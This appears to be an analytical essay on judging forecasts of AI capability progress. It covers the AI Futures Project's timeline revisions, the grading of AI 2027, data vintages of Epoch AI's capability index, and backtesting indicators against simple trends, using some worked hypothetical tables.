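Forecasts of FrontierMath scores provide rare evidence of how forecasters respond to a surprise. In late 2024, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast made before that news was about 30% below the eventual outcome, and the median made after it was about 10% too high. Epoch AI calls this slight over-updating, but ignoring the news would have left forecasters much further off. OpenAI's reported score was also too high by the standard later used to settle the forecasts. OpenAI had run the test itself, and Epoch AI's own tests gave o3 at most 18.7%.

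### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The AI Futures Project publicly revises its forecast dates and explains why, so its forecasts show how hard it is to tell whether a date changed because of new indicator data or because of a change in method.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The project attributes this mainly to better modeling of how much AI speeds up AI research before coding is fully automated, and it says the change of model mattered more than new evidence. Lifland's personal median moved less, from 2030 to mid-2032. The milestone also changed, from a "superhuman coder" to the slightly less demanding automated coder, so the delay would have been a little longer if the definition had stayed the same.

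In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, both about 18 months earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists several reasons. They switched to METR's newer task suite and added three newly tested models. They also cut their estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

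A simple exponential calculation shows roughly how much each of Kokotajlo's changes mattered. Going from 1.5 hours to three years of work (6,000 hours) takes 12.0 doublings, and going from 1.5 hours to one year takes 10.4.

| Horizon required | 5.5 months per doubling | 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Three years of work | 66 months | 48 months |
| One year of work | 57 months | 42 months |

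The two changes together save 24 months, of which the faster doubling accounts for 16 to 18, depending on which change comes first. (The project's full model gives earlier dates because it lets growth speed up.)

The project cites new models for its faster doubling time, but a large part of the April change may come from remeasuring earlier progress. METR's new suite had by itself cut the doubling time since 2023 from 5.4 months to 4.3, mostly by changing the estimates for models METR had already tested. That reduction is nearly as large as the forecasters' entire revision.

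In August the dates moved slightly earlier again, but the method also changed a good deal. The AI Futures Project added its uplift and revenue methods and corrected an approximation that had made forecasts too early. It also began to forecast assuming that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. Only some of the forecasters had previously allowed for deliberate slowdowns, so an earlier date could partly result from this change in what they were forecasting.

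Forecasters can separate the effect of new data from the effect of a new method by running the old method on the new data before they change anything. In a hypothetical case, the old method gives 48 months on the old data and 40 on the new data, while the new method gives 34 on the new data. The new data then account for 8 months of the 14-month revision, and the new method accounts for 6.

These revisions can't show whether the forecasters overreacted, because the error-on-revision regression needs outcomes and there are none yet. The move to later dates and then earlier ones is weak evidence of overreaction, since the December delay came from a change of model. A reversal could also easily be chance when there have been only four revisions, counting the November update. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model and most of their data, so following both adds little to following one.

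### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project also compares events with its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) expresses each quantitative prediction as a pace, where 100% means that the world is moving as fast as the scenario. The overall pace was about 65% in February. By August the project put it at roughly 70–90%, depending on which metrics the graders include and how they combine them.

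The February grade depended heavily on how the predictions were combined. Averages across categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, while across individual predictions the mean was 75% and the median 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so counting predictions individually gave nearly half the weight to compute, which was mostly on pace. The project prefers to average categories because it considers compute less central. That is sensible, but someone who wanted a higher grade could have defended counting predictions individually.

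The grade for a single indicator can be just as uncertain. The 80% time horizon was moving at 104% of the pace in a typical scenario-speed run of the project's April 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph the project originally published, which contained an error. Coding uplift scored badly mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of where it started. Suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.6 in a year, and the forecasters now think it rose from 1.0 to 1.3. Uplift would have gained 0.1 of the predicted 0.4 when measured from the scenario's starting point, a pace of 25%, but 0.3 when measured from the revised starting point, a pace of 75%.

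For the August grade, the project removed predictions whose dates had long passed, including those about mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of these fell far short. *AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%. That is 2.5 of the predicted 13 percentage points, or 19% of the predicted pace. Removing a prediction at 19% from a set of 15 with a mean of 75% would raise the mean to 79%.

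The effect can be larger when the grade averages categories. Suppose a benchmark category contains only SWE-bench Verified at 19% and the time horizon at 104%. Removing SWE-bench Verified raises the category from 62% to 104%, and with five equally weighted categories the overall grade rises by about 8 points, even though actual progress hasn't changed. Removals can also lower the grade. The project also dropped its compute predictions for late 2025, and removing predictions that were on pace tends to lower an average.

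Whether to drop expired predictions depends on what the grade is for. Kokotajlo uses it to judge how fast the world is moving now, and a prediction about mid-2025 is of little use for that. Judging how accurate the scenario's forecasts were requires every prediction, especially the bad misses. The August figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of current pace but a poor measure of accuracy, and its rise from 65% doesn't prove that progress sped up. Grading the old and new sets on the same day would show how much of the rise came from removing predictions.

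There is also a case for discounting the SWE-bench miss, because the scenario's predicted score of 85% may have been unachievable. If all the faulty problems that OpenAI later found were impossible, the highest achievable score was 83.6%. But the forecasters chose the benchmark, and choosing good indicators is part of forecasting.

### Fixing the target and the rule

Forecasters can test their indicators without waiting for the automated coder to arrive. In a backtest, they make a forecast using only the data available at some past date, then compare it with what happened. Repeating this for several dates shows whether a set of indicators would have been useful.

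The target has to be something that has already happened several times and that resembles what the forecaster ultimately cares about. For the automated coder, one candidate is the share of real software tasks that the best agent completes six months after each forecast. The gap between forecast and outcome should be long enough to matter, because an indicator that predicts next month's scores well may be useless a year ahead.

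The forecaster should then write down which version of each measure counts, who does the scoring and how to calculate the error. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog cites a METR result in which the implied time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from about 50 minutes to about 8 when software project maintainers, rather than automatic tests, judged the work. A forecast that was nearly perfect by one of these standards could therefore be wrong by a factor of six by the other.

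Analysis choices also matter. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), most reasonable changes to its calculations would lower recent 50% horizons, and many would raise 80% horizons. The changed estimates generally stay within METR's published intervals, which are very wide, but a forecaster who could choose the calculation after seeing the result could often decide which forecast won. OSWorld had a related problem, because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, halfway through the year that people were forecasting.

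### Using the data as they stood

The next step is to rebuild the data that a forecaster could have had at each past date, which economists call a data vintage. Deleting the newer models from today's ECI table isn't enough, because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together. A new test result can therefore change an old model's score even if nobody has retested that model.

Comparing the index at two dates shows how far its scores can move. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists scores from late 2025 on the original scale. A linear conversion that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 makes them comparable with the table that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026.

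| Model | Late 2025, converted | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 138.3 | 136.6 | −1.7 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.7 | +1.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139.8 | 141.8 | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.0 | +2.3 |
| o3 | 146.7 | 147.1 | +0.4 |

All five models came out before the earlier vintage. Epoch AI also changed its formula and added benchmarks between the two dates, and some entries may cover different settings of a model, so refitting isn't the only reason the scores differ. A forecaster working in 2025 would have seen only the older scores. From o1-mini to GPT-5, scores grow by 13.0 points a year in the older vintage and 14.8 in the newer one. A backtest that uses the newer scores for a forecast from August 2025 shows a faster trend partly because of tests that came later.

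A backtest also has to exclude any reading published after its forecast date. A backtest for 20 April 2026, for example, has to leave out METR's reading for Claude Mythos Preview, because the model already existed but METR hadn't yet published the reading.

The simplest remedy is to save a copy of every series with each forecast. When no copy exists, a forecaster can rerun the index's public code on only the scores that were public by the date in question. This is better than using today's table, but not as good as a saved copy because it still uses today's formula.

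### Comparing with a simple trend

An indicator is useful only if it improves on a simpler method, usually a straight line through past values of the target. Epoch AI backtested such a line in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Extrapolating the best models' capability from the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capability over the following year. Epoch AI deliberately chose an unfavourable date, just before the first reasoning models, and every model that set a record afterwards was a reasoning model.

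The same paper's estimates give a rough upper limit on the error. When Epoch AI allowed the trend's slope to change, it estimated 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards. A forecast that continued the earlier slope would have been 0.34 units too low after a year, or about seven months of progress at the average pace of 0.55 units a year. A line fitted in September would already have included some of the faster months, so its error should have been smaller.

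The result depends heavily on the period used to fit the trend. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, a line fitted to the five record-setting models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 rises only 2.3 ECI points a year. Extending that line to August 2025 gives a forecast of 131, but GPT-5 scored 150. Leaving out GPT-4, whose score may be too high, raises the forecast to 143.

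A forecast from August 2025 is far more accurate. A line through the six record-setting reasoning models up to GPT-5 rises 14.0 points a year. Seven more models set records over the next ten months, and the line predicts their scores with a root-mean-square error of 1.2 points, or about a month of progress. For Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the line gives 162.1 and the actual score was 162.5.

These calculations use the 2026 vintage and score the line only on days when a new record appeared, and both choices may make it look more accurate than it is. On 13 August 2026, for example, Epoch AI's trend stood at 164.5, but the record was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5. Even so, an error of 1.2 points in a steady period would be hard to beat with a more complicated set of indicators. It would be more useful to test whether any indicator could have been used to predict the change in September 2024,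 but a backtest that starts in 2025 can't show that.

Forecasters can test a warning rule on artificial data, where they know whether progress sped up. Epoch AI did this for a rule that looks for a bend in the trend. With moderate noise, the rule detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations without acceleration, and this rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If the pace doubled in one period out of four and the rule detected every doubling, only 47% of its alarms would be real. Epoch AI recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

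### Leaving out one indicator at a time

A forecaster can find out what each indicator contributes by repeating the whole backtest without it. The numbers below are invented. They are errors, in percentage points at four past dates, in forecasts of the share of real software tasks that the best agent completes. A plus sign means the forecast was too high. The combined forecasts are simple averages.

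| Forecast | Date 1 | Date 2 | Date 3 | Date 4 | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon alone | +7 | −2 | +5 | −4 | 4.8 |
| General index alone | +8 | +7 | +6 | +5 | 6.6 |
| Revenue alone | −9 | +1 | −8 | +5 | 6.5 |
| All three | +2 | +2 | +1 | +2 | 1.8 |
| Without time horizon | −0.5 | +4 | −1 | +5 | 3.3 |
| Without general index | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| Without revenue | +7.5 | +2.5 | +5.5 | +0.5 | 4.8 |
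| Simple trend | −4 | +2 | −3 | +2 | 2.9 |

Revenue is almost the worst indicator on its own, but removing it harms the combined forecast more than removing any other indicator. Its errors usually go in the opposite direction from the time horizon's, so the two cancel. A forecaster who ranked indicators by their individual records would have wrongly dropped revenue.

Removing the general index nearly halves the error, because its forecasts are always too high. Correcting its forecasts might work better than removing them. They are 6.5 points too high on average, and subtracting that average from each lowers the error of the three-indicator forecast from 1.8 to 0.6. However, the average uses all four outcomes, which no forecaster could have known in advance, so a fair test would estimate the correction at each date from earlier errors only.

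Four dates are also too few to be confident about removing the index. If the index made no difference, a paired t-test on the differences in squared error would still show a gap this large about 15% of the time. More frequent forecasts add limited evidence, because six-month forecasts made a month apart have five of their six months in common. Two years of monthly forecasts cover only about four separate six-month periods.

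Overlapping indicators should be removed together when testing whether a forecast needs them. ECI scores closely track METR's time horizons, so dropping the time horizon leaves some of its information in the ECI. If only one is removed at a time, each could look dispensable even if the forecast needs one of them. The same applies within an index. Epoch AI notes that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight. Removing only one half would then show little effect.

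Ten indicators can form 1,023 sets, and if a forecaster tests them all on a handful of past dates, some will do very well by luck. The forecaster should use the leave-one-out results to choose a set, then judge it on dates not used to choose it. With so little AI history, most of those dates will have to be in the future, so the forecaster should publish the chosen set, its weights and its forecasts before the next readings arrive.
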